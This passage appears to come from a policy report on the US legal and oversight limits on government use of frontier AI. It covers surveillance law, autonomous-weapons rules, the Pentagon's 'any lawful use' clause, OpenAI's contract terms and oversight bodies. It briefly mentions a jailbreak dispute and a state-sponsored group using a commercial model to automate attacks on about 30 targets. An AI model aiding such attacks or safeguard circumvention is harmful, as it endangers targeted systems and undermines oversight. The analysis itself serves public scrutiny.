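At this stage one statute does address the protest itself. The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to keep records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute authorises the record, the person consents, or the record is pertinent to an authorised law enforcement activity. The last exception matters most, because if someone at the protest broke a window, the agency could claim that all 5,000 profiles belonged to its investigation. A court might well reject that claim, but only if someone on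 the list found out and sued. FBI guidelines also forbid monitoring people *solely* because they exercise their First Amendment rights, so having a second purpose may satisfy the guidelines.

Suing over the profiles alone would be hard. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court voted five to four to dismiss a challenge to the Army's collection of information on civilians' lawful political activity, because the plaintiffs claimed only that the programme deterred them from speaking and showed no specific harm.

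The law becomes much stricter when the agency acts on a profile. The agency needs probable cause to arrest someone, and attending a protest isn't a crime. It is not allowed to punish people for their speech, though they would have to prove that their speech was the motive. An extra search at the airport or a delayed application is harder to challenge, because the person may never learn the reason for it.

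The guest post on Astral Codex Ten therefore overstates the case when it says agencies can do anything with purchased data, but its main point is right. The government could complete most of this example without asking a court, and an "all lawful uses" clause would oblige the supplier to let its model help.

### What Section 215 permitted in secret

The example assumes that agencies follow the public meaning of each law, but they have sometimes relied on secret interpretations. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the bulk collection of Americans' phone and internet records, claiming inherent presidential power. The guest post on Astral Codex Ten recounts that senior Justice Department officials threatened to resign over the programme and that the government later based it on statute instead.

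For phone records, that basis was Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the government obtain business records if it had reasonable grounds to believe they were "relevant" to an authorised investigation into terrorism or espionage. An ordinary reader would take this to mean the records of suspects and the people around them. From 2006 the FISA court accepted the government's view that the section covered the records of nearly every call in the country. The government argued that analysts couldn't find the few relevant records without a complete collection to search.

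For years, analysts could follow up to three links from a suspect's number. If each number had 75 new contacts, the third link alone would reach 75 × 75 × 75, or about 422,000 numbers.

Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011 while this interpretation was classified. Members could attend secret briefings, but voters could not know what their representatives were renewing. The court first wrote a full opinion explaining its reading of the statute in August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden's disclosures. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorised the programme, and Congress then ended bulk collection under it.

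For about nine years, the officials who ran the programme and the judges who approved it considered it lawful. A company that had agreed to "all lawful uses" in 2010 would have had no contractual ground to refuse to analyse those records. Even a company that suspected the programme was illegal couldn't have checked, because it was not allowed to read the legal interpretation on which the programme relied.

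Secret court rulings remain a problem. Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans* reproduces a WIRED report on a FISA court ruling from March 2026. According to the report, the court objected to search filters that let analysts pull up Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law requires, but it still approved another year of surveillance. The government says it reviews such rulings for release within 180 days. That period ended on 13 September, and the ruling was still secret when two senators demanded an explanation. Homeland Security Newswire's opinion article *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* points out that unlogged searches don't appear in audits or annual counts, so officials can report excellent compliance while the filters are in use.

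### Weapons and soldiers

Congress and international treaties regulate armed force in general. Commanders must distinguish fighters from civilians, for example, and may not order attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians. But no American statute bans autonomous weapons or requires a person to approve each attack.

The main rules on autonomous weapons are in Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot (a "human in the loop"), although people often say it does. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive this review when there is an urgent military need.

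A guest post on Astral Codex Ten goes too far when it argues that the directive imposes no meaningful constraint because "appropriate" is undefined and the department that wants the weapon decides what the word means. The directive also requires realistic testing, and a weapon that fails its tests may never reach the senior reviewers. But the Pentagon can change the directive without a vote in Congress. A 2023 statute requires it only to notify congressional committees within 30 days.

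The directive already covers Emil Michael's example of a drone swarm attacking a base. It exempts some human-supervised systems from senior review when they defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle one by one. The legal dispute is therefore mostly about weapons that search for targets or select people as targets.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the revision should be limited because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

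The Pentagon had already changed its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both can be true, since the official was referring to current practice. The doctrine isn't classified, but the Pentagon hasn't released it.

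The most important limit on the use of force at home is the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The Insurrection Act is the best-known exception. The 1878 law doesn't apply to civilian agencies or, usually, to the National Guard under a governor's command. It restricts soldiers from making arrests far more clearly than from analysing data, and another statute lets the military give the police information that it collects in its normal operations. Prosecutors, who work for the executive, have almost never brought charges under the 1878 law.

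| Limit | What it covers | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Government searches | Courts by interpretation, or a constitutional amendment |
| FISA, including Section 702 | Surveillance for foreign intelligence | Congress |
| Privacy Act | Federal records of political activity | Congress |
| Posse Comitatus Act | Soldiers enforcing civilian law | Congress |
| Executive Order 12333 | Intelligence agencies' handling of information about Americans | The president |
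| 2024 framework on purchased data | Sensitive data that intelligence agencies buy | The director of national intelligence |
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapons | The Pentagon |
| Targeting doctrine | How the armed forces choose targets | The Pentagon |

### Two presidential memoranda

The executive branch once adopted a rule that closely fit the protest example. In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 on AI. Its accompanying framework prohibited national security agencies from using AI to profile or track people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights, including free assembly. The framework also prohibited removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons.

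On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds that memorandum and its "associated guidance". The new memorandum tells agencies not to use AI to censor free speech or embed ideological bias, and not to conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The surveillance ban adds little to existing law. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed the references to civil liberties as lip service. That is a little harsh, since the text does make commanders and agency heads responsible for following privacy law. Still, an agency that profiled protesters under a favourable reading of the Privacy Act would have breached the Biden framework, unless it also had another purpose, but would not breach the new one.

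The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that missions depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, though agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* describes this requirement as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

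### The Pentagon's standard clause

The wording that Anthropic refused came from a strategy memo that Hegseth signed on 9 January. In it, the Department of War (2026) ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by 8 July. It also ordered them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

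The difference between statutes and internal rules is especially important because Hegseth's memo sets up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not found in statute. Directive 3000.09 is such a requirement, and the memo does not exempt it. Read literally, then, "any lawful use" obliges a supplier to accept limits that the customer may waive. Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't reliably do what their users intend.

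The clause reverses a long-standing approach in federal procurement rules, which have generally required agencies to buy commercial software under the licence offered to the public, provided it is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. A supplier's usage policy would therefore normally have applied to the agency too. Other standard clauses already favoured the government. It can end most contracts for its own convenience, and a contractor that disputes an instruction must usually keep working until the dispute is resolved. The Pentagon can negotiate different terms for experimental technology, so some AI agreements may not include these clauses.

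### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI published parts of its agreement, so outsiders can compare its promises with the text. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit. OpenAI claims the deal has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's.

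The first version, announced on 28 February, allowed "all lawful purposes". It barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment, not human control of each attack, so this condition might rarely apply. On surveillance, the text prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, consistent with existing authorities. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, noted that "private information" did not cover data bought from brokers.

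Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded within days that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 2 March the company announced new language, in which the Pentagon agreed that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon also said it understood this to prohibit deliberate tracking, including with commercially acquired personal data.

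The amendment appears to be a real limit. The government interprets the law as allowing it to buy and analyse such data, so a clause forbidding this goes beyond the law. In the protest example, the Pentagon could not ask OpenAI's model to profile the 5,000 attendees. If that is what the clause means, the Pentagon accepted a restriction from OpenAI much like one it had just punished Anthropic for.

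A government lawyer could argue that the clause prohibits only what existing laws prohibit, because it opens with the words "Consistent with applicable laws". That reading is hard to defend, because the mention of purchased data in the second sentence would then add almost nothing. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave more room for interpretation. An analyst searching a purchased dataset for foreign agents might produce profiles of thousands of Americans and call them incidental. The clause also doesn't cover most foreign visitors, or the many immigrants who live in the country but are not US persons.

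Altman said the Pentagon had also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services. The contract clauses OpenAI quoted don't include this affirmation. OpenAI wrote that serving those agencies would require a new agreement, while Townhall quotes Altman as saying it would require "a follow-on modification to our contract". Either way, OpenAI and the Pentagon could remove the limit without telling the public. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's shifting messages that week raised more questions about how far it would go to satisfy the government.

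### Fixed at signing or moving with the law

OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules in force when it was signed, so later changes to those rules can't loosen the contract's limits. The published text supports this claim for only some of the rules.

| Term in OpenAI's agreement | Fixed or moving? |
|---|---|
| Use for all lawful purposes | Moves, since it refers to "applicable law" without a date |
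| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Probably moves, since the policy has no date |
| Testing of autonomous systems under Directive 3000.09 | Fixed on its face, since it names the version of 25 January 2023 |
| Handling of private information under FISA, Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives | Probably moves, since it names no versions |
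| Domestic law enforcement only as the Posse Comitatus Act and other law permit | Probably moves with those laws |
| No deliberate surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data | Fixed until the parties amend it, if it goes beyond existing law |

The contract's only dated reference is in its testing requirement. If the Pentagon rewrote its directive to require human control in fewer cases, it would still have to test its systems to the 2023 standard, but the ban on directing weapons would probably cover fewer cases. A national security lawyer consulted for a guest post on Astral Codex Ten was very sceptical that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed. OpenAI could reply that both parties shared its reading of the contract, and courts sometimes consider such evidence when a text is ambiguous. But a company that wants a fixed limit can write it into the contract,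 as OpenAI did for testing.

### The company's defence and the critics' reply

OpenAI's defence rests on enforcement as well as wording. Its models run in the cloud, where the company operates classifiers, programs that detect and block forbidden requests. OpenAI wrote that it "retain[s] full discretion" over these safeguards. Its security-cleared staff work alongside the government, and it can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. OpenAI would therefore be better placed to discover a violation than Anthropic, which could not see what users typed.

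OpenAI also argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only deal rules out. The guest post on Astral Codex Ten replied that a model in the cloud can steer a drone remotely, as human pilots do. This is possible, though a drone is less useful if the enemy can jam its connection. The post added that OpenAI's limits would work only if its classifiers could block some lawful uses, and asked to see a contract clause guaranteeing that. Its complaint that the contract adds nothing to existing surveillance law is now out of date because of the later amendment on purchased data, but its question about the classifiers still applies.

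The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of AI systems their missions depend on. A company that runs and updates its own classifiers can do that, which creates a problem for OpenAI. OpenAI might comply by getting approval for each change to its classifiers, but it would then lose full discretion over them. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling that trained refusals count as manipulation put more pressure on OpenAI.

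OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the new wording addressed the gaps in the original. According to TechRadar, he added that the world should not have to rely on trust in AI companies or intelligence agencies for its safety.

### Google and other suppliers

Less is public about the terms of Google, xAI and other suppliers. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company, but that request doesn't add OpenAI's amendment to other companies' contracts. The January memo does apply to all of them. Unless a company negotiated an exception, its contract should now contain the phrase "any lawful use", which means the contract's limits will change when the law changes.

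OpenAI also claimed that some other companies had reduced or removed their models' guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. It named none of them and stood to benefit from the comparison. If the claim is right, the January memo affected those companies most, because it ordered the removal of their main remaining safeguard. In the protest example, the outcome may depend on the supplier, since the agency could choose a model whose contract lacks OpenAI's clause.

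### European exemptions

European law leaves the same gap. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and regulates others, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private company operates them. The exemption depends on the purpose, so the act would apply if a police force used the same system for ordinary law enforcement. A European government that profiled protesters could therefore avoid the act only by treating the work as a matter of national security.

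The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, excludes national defence altogether. Countries also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities will respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. The United States signed the convention under President Biden, but a signature alone doesn't bind it to the terms.

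The European Convention on Human Rights gives Europeans a protection that neither text creates, because it applies to intelligence agencies. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that bulk interception needs independent authorisation at the outset and safeguards at every later stage, including when analysts select and examine the material. American law leaves that selection and examination mostly unregulated. However, the case concerned intercepted messages, and the court did not decide whether the same safeguards apply to data that a government buys.

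## Who can oversee the government's use

A legal limit on how agencies use AI protects citizens only if someone outside those agencies can discover a breach and act on it. In the United States, congressional committees, courts, inspectors general, a privacy board and the press do this, occasionally with help from suppliers. President Trump has weakened some of these bodies since 2025, and Congress designed most of them to oversee surveillance by people rather than by AI.

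### What the Church Committee left behind

Much of the oversight system goes back to a Senate investigation that Frank Church chaired in 1975 and 1976. His committee found that the FBI had secretly worked to discredit and break up lawful political groups, and had tried to destroy Martin Luther King's reputation. The CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters. For about 30 years, telegraph companies had given the National Security Agency (NSA) and its predecessors copies of millions of telegrams. The committee also found that Congress had rarely asked what the agencies were doing.

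Congress then set up a permanent intelligence committee in each chamber and, in 1978, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court). It added an independent inspector general for the CIA in 1989 and a privacy board after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The reforms of the 1970s focused on how agencies collect information, which made sense when an agency could do little with messages nobody had time to read. In the telegram programme's last years, NSA analysts read about 150,000 telegrams a month. If each were 200 tokens long, a model could read a month's telegrams for $3 at the price Dwarkesh Patel assumed for reading camera footage. Yet the FISA court has no say when an agency buys records and has a model build profiles from them.

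The reforms also relied on witnesses. Church's investigators pieced the programmes together from memos and interviews with people who had run them. An automated programme may involve fewer such people, and they may not know what a model did with their instructions. Auditors usually treat a search as one deliberate act that an analyst can justify afterwards. But a model can run thousands of searches from a single instruction, and it isn't obvious which of them need justifying.

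### Congress

By law, the agencies must keep the two intelligence committees informed of what they do. The committees can subpoena officials, and Congress can refuse money or change the law. But members can't easily tell voters what they have learned.

Senator Ron Wyden, who sits on the Senate committee, ran into this problem over the FISA court's secret March 2026 ruling on search filters. His office announced in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* that the committee's leaders from both parties had promised to get the ruling declassified. They asked the administration to publish it by 15 May, but Wyden (2026) told his colleagues in June that the administration had refused. He left a classified letter about the ruling in a secure Senate office and urged them to read it before they voted. The Constitution protects senators from prosecution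 for what they say on the Senate floor, but a senator who read out the ruling there could lose a committee seat. The government had released the previous year's opinion, with redactions, in September 2025 (ODNI, 2025).

Congress's control over money is also weaker than it looks. The administration asked for $350 billion of its 2027 defence budget through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate and bypasses the annual spending bills. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, the request included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. Appropriators in both chambers resisted, and by early December the plan seemed to have stalled. If the plan had passed, the Pentagon would have received much of its AI money without returning to Congress each year, and it would have had more computing power that no supplier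 could switch off.

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and take over the committees on 3 January. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Adam Smith, in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, wants more public testimony and a new subcommittee for investigations. Jim Himes, the incoming chair of the House Intelligence Committee, has promised "aggressive" oversight. But more hearings won't necessarily bring tighter limits. Himes also wants to renew Section 702, the foreign surveillance law that lapsed in June, before his own party takes control, because he expects the next Congress to write a very different version (Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* (2026)).

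### Courts

The FISA court reads classified applications and can refuse them or demand changes. For Section 702, it approves general rules for up to a year at a time, as the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) explains, rather than each target. It usually hears only the government's side, though since 2015 it has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue against it. The court relies on the government to report its own breaches. In March it objected to the filters but let the surveillance continue, which suggests that judges hesitate to stop a programme they consider valuable.

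Ordinary courts have much more power over agencies, but someone has to bring a case. A plaintiff needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the court can trace to the defendant, and people under secret surveillance seldom know enough to show one. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by five votes to four because the lawyers and journalists who sued could only speculate that the government had intercepted their messages. The government had assured the justices that it would notify defendants if it used Section 702 evidence against them, but prosecutors had not been doing so.

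Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident who pleaded guilty in a terrorism case in 2012, learned of the Section 702 surveillance in his case two years later, while in prison. In December 2024, more than a decade after his plea, a federal judge ruled that the FBI should have had a warrant to search for his messages among those collected, but she allowed the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith.

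Even a plaintiff with standing may lose because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. A court may have to dismiss a case if nobody can argue it without that evidence. Someone whose name a model put on a watchlist would probably have trouble both establishing standing and getting past the privilege. Anthropic had neither problem, because Hegseth had announced its punishment on social media.

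### Inspectors general and the privacy board

Inspectors general work inside the agencies and can see most of their records, including classified ones. They can't order an agency to stop a practice, but their reports go to Congress and sometimes to the public. In 2007, the Justice Department's inspector general revealed that the FBI had misused its power to demand phone and financial records without a judge's approval. The defence secretary can block some of the Pentagon inspector general's investigations on national security grounds, but must tell Congress.

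In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. In September, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress notice and reasons, but she did not reinstate them. Their replacements have the same legal powers but may be more reluctant to use them, knowing that their predecessors were dismissed.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews counterterrorism programmes. Like an inspector general, it can only advise, but its advice has mattered. In 2014 it concluded that the bulk phone-records programme lacked a sound legal basis, and Congress ended the programme the next year. The board should have five members, but Trump dismissed its three Democrats in January 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Fires Democrats from Privacy Oversight Board*, 2025), leaving one member. Travis LeBlanc, one of those dismissed,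 told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that the board needs at least three members to conduct business.

The board still issues reports, including one in April 2026 that supported Section 702. Wyden objected that the board's only remaining member had served in Trump's Justice Department. A spokesperson answered that staff were following rules the full board had adopted in October 2024, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). That explains why staff could write the report, but the report still lacked the disagreement that members from two parties would have brought to it.

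A president can also disable the board by leaving seats empty. In 2017, when the board was about to lose its quorum, members hurried to finish several classified reports, including a detailed study of the CIA (The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017)).

### The press, whistleblowers and suppliers

Reporters have no right to see classified material and can't stop a programme, but they can inform everyone who might be able to stop it. The public learned of the FISA court's March ruling from the New York Times on 9 April (The American Prospect, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* relied on three people who asked for anonymity.

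People who leak national security secrets to reporters take a serious risk, because the Espionage Act has no exception for leaks in the public interest. In April 2025 the Justice Department withdrew a rule that had largely kept prosecutors from seizing reporters' records to find leakers, and in January 2026 FBI agents searched a Washington Post reporter's home. Intelligence employees can legally complain to an inspector general instead. To take an urgent complaint to Congress themselves, they first need instructions from the head of their agency on how to do so securely, which gives the agency a chance to delay. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* includes a section on getting those instructions to whistleblowers on time.

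A supplier might notice misuse before anyone in government reports it, but only if it can see how agencies use its model. OpenAI's cleared staff may be able to see this, though Anthropic could not. But if a cleared employee recognised a violation, secrecy law would forbid them from telling the press, just as it would forbid an official. OpenAI could end the contract but might be unable to explain why.

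### Who sees the models first

While these overseers struggle to see what agencies do with AI, the executive has been getting earlier access to the models. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which tells officials to design a framework for developers of "covered frontier models". The NSA director decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners.

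The order calls this framework voluntary, and nothing in it compels a company to take part. It also says that the section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or pre-clearance. Fried was therefore wrong to write that the order *requires* early access. But the disclaimer doesn't limit the government's other powers, and ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, attributes the ban partly to a disagreement over a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It accepts that early access is voluntary but warns that the government can also compel companies to provide what they now offer.

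The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the arrangement voluntary in name only. The think tank, a frequent critic of Trump, points to OpenAI, which limited its GPT-5.6 preview on 26 June at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI may have agreed willingly, but the government had just forced a competitor's models offline. In some ways the arrangement is worse than licensing, since a licensing law would normally give companies published criteria and a right of appeal. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it.

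The case for early access resembles the case for controlling the spread of weapons. A model that finds flaws in software can help defenders fix them or attackers exploit them, so the government benefits from testing it before criminals and foreign states can use it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares such models to sensors and lasers, which also have civilian and military uses. But it notes that a voluntary scheme may miss developers who decline to join. Attackers also don't always need the newest model. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model, and software built around it, to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025.

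Restricting access also widens the gap between what the state can do and what citizens can do. The government's lead is only a month, and most citizens would never use a model to look for software flaws. The larger problem is that the public doesn't know whether the government may use its early copy for anything besides testing. The order leaves conditions on use to the unpublished framework, and it gives Congress, the courts and inspectors general no early access. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly naming its own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and excluding the opposition. There is no evidence that this has happened, but with secret criteria the opposition might not find out if it did.

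RUSI contrasts the American order with the EU's AI Act, which gives a European regulator published powers to request information and evaluate models. The Center for American Progress concedes that Trump's action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to let presidents restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. This would preserve most of the security benefit and let someone outside the executive branch check the president's reasons.

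The June national security memorandum keeps oversight inside the executive branch too. If an agency waives the rule against suppliers that repeatedly breach the memorandum's policies, it must notify two presidential advisers, but the published text does not require it to tell Congress. The text also gives citizens no right to sue if officials breach its civil-liberties rules. It defines "AI incident response" but does not use the term elsewhere, though the classified annex may.

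### Bills before Congress

The most detailed proposals are in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. The Pentagon's directive already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the bill would spell this out by requiring that operators can supervise an autonomous weapon, interrupt it and take manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The military would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target and keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

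Much of the bill repeats existing Pentagon policy, but putting that policy in statute would prevent Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board from waiving it, since the board can waive only requirements that aren't in statute. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, which makes it more permissive than it may sound. It would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds. It is also less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills.

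| Proposal | Main provisions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate defence bill (S. 4784) | Human control of weapons, targeting records, incident repository | Committee approved it 18–9 in June; no vote on the bill by the full Senate |
| House defence bill (H.R. 8800) | The House's version, which negotiators must reconcile with the Senate's | House passed it 216–212 in July |
| Intelligence authorisation bill (S. 4615) | Transparency about agencies' AI, instructions for whistleblowers | Senate committee approved it |
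| Gillibrand bill (S. 4656) | Accountable military use of AI, no AI targeting of nuclear weapons | With a Senate committee since June |
| Surveillance Accountability Act (H.R. 8470) | Probable cause before federal police access private digital data | With a House committee since April |
| Section 702 renewal (S. 1318) | Extension to 2029, monthly review of FBI searches | House passed it in April; Senate voted against taking it up in June |

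On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the process for a vote on a large package that may include the defence bill. The parties were still arguing over whether it should cut off money for the war with Iran (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January, every bill in the table expires. Also on 3 December, without waiting for Congress, the Pentagon published a timetable for a new command for autonomous warfare, though Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support for the command in the defence bill is uncertain.

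### Using AI to watch the agencies

Frontier AI could also help overseers. A computer system can log every request, and a model can read far more of the log than human auditors can. Suppose an agency's models run a million searches a day, or 365 million a year. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each, checking them all would take about 30,000 full-time staff. Thirty reviewers could check a random sample of one search in a thousand. If a corrupt official had made 20 searches on political opponents, the sample would have about a 2% chance of including any of them.

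Suppose a model reads the whole log and flags one search in 10,000. Three reviewers could check all 36,500 flagged searches in a year. If the model also caught 80% of abusive searches, and its errors were independent, it would almost certainly flag at least one of the official's 20. If those searches were so alike that the model caught either all or none of them, it would still have about an 80% chance of catching them. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that a model can detect political abuse this well, but the example illustrates how much better automated review could be than sampling if the log is complete.

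The dispute over search filters shows how a log can be incomplete. FBI Director Kash Patel said that more than 99% of the bureau's searches complied with the rules, and described a "continuous double audit" (Homeland Security Newswire), but neither the figure nor the audit would have covered unlogged searches. The Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for tighter surveillance law, says that the Justice Department shut down one FBI filter in 2024 and that the bureau then used a similar one, seemingly with the department's approval. Demand Progress, another campaign group, says the government kept no audit trail. Outsiders can't check either account because the ruling is secret. Banner and Backbone describes a House bill to renew Section 702 that would have the Office of the Director of National Intelligence conduct a monthly review of every FBI search for an American's information. If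 officials decided that using a filter wasn't a search, the reviewers would miss it too.

A better design would record requests on the servers that run the model, where analysts' tools can't bypass the log, and compare the total with the computing power used. Each entry could carry a code calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's code. If an outside body received the latest code every hour, the agency could not alter or delete an old entry without causing a mismatch. That body could detect tampering without holding the secrets, but someone independent would still have to read the entries to find abuse.

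An inspector general could hold the full log, but the president can dismiss inspectors general. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, is harder for a president to control because he can't remove its head on his own. However, intelligence agencies have often resisted its audits. Giving copies to both would make it harder for either branch to hide a problem, but would also give foreign spies two targets. A supplier would be a poor choice as the only holder, since it wants to keep the government as a customer and the government may punish it for objecting.

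Whoever holds the logs will need their own staff and models to read them. The privacy board (PCLOB) reported that it used no AI covered by federal AI policy and did not expect to (*Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). If overseers borrow the agency's model, it may miss the same things in review that it missed in use. Automatic checks also have to apply someone's interpretation of the law. In 2010, a compliance program using the government's interpretation of "relevant" would have approved and accurately logged the collection of nearly every American's phone records.

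## Historical and statistical studies of surveillance and repression

Better logs and auditors matter most if surveillance gives a government power over its citizens. Economists and political scientists have tried to measure that power. Much of their best data comes from China, where local governments buy a lot of surveillance technology and publish many of the contracts. None of the data extends past 2021, so it covers cameras, databases, phone records and informers, but not frontier models.

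### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether Chinese police buy facial recognition because of unrest, and whether it then reduces unrest. They identified the purchases in a database of nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They measured unrest using a database compiled automatically from news reports, which contained 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They compared 344 prefectures, the administrative level above counties, quarter by quarter.

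When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation measures how much a quantity typically varies), police purchases in the next quarter were 0.20 standard deviations higher. This doesn't prove that unrest caused the purchases, since a fast-growing city might have more of both. The study therefore also examined unrest influenced by the weather. On a day when people are protesting somewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a particular city join them, but it has nothing to do with the local police's plans. If purchases also rise after unrest that the weather helped cause, unrest is probably the reason.

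A statistical procedure took 18 weather measures, their combinations, and whether unrest was happening elsewhere that day, and picked the combinations that best predicted local unrest. This method gave a larger estimated effect on purchases, 0.35 to 0.38. The exact size is uncertain because the procedure relies on random draws, and the median estimate across 100 sets of draws was 0.24.

It is harder to test whether the technology works. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of unrest. Beraja and his colleagues tested whether protest-friendly weather produced less unrest in places where the police already had more AI. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in such weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the police had one standard deviation more AI,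 the same weather raised unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, about a quarter less. The reduction was more than half when AI and high-resolution cameras were counted together. Cameras alone had no detectable effect, which fits the theory that governments could already collect far more than their staff could watch.

AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies did not weaken the effect of the weather, which makes it less likely that police AI merely reflects a richer or better-run local government. But although the weather is random, police ownership of AI is not, so a force that buys facial recognition may also have become tougher in other ways. The study could check only some of these, such as police hiring and local politicians' career incentives. The result is also statistically significant at the 5% level in only two of its four main versions, and the database records only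 unrest that journalists report.

In an interview about his book *The Sentinel State* (Cheung 2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that control in China depends less on facial recognition and GPS tracking than on the people who work for the surveillance state. A technology can make an existing organisation more effective without being the main source of its power, so Pei's view is compatible with that of Beraja and colleagues, who don't claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

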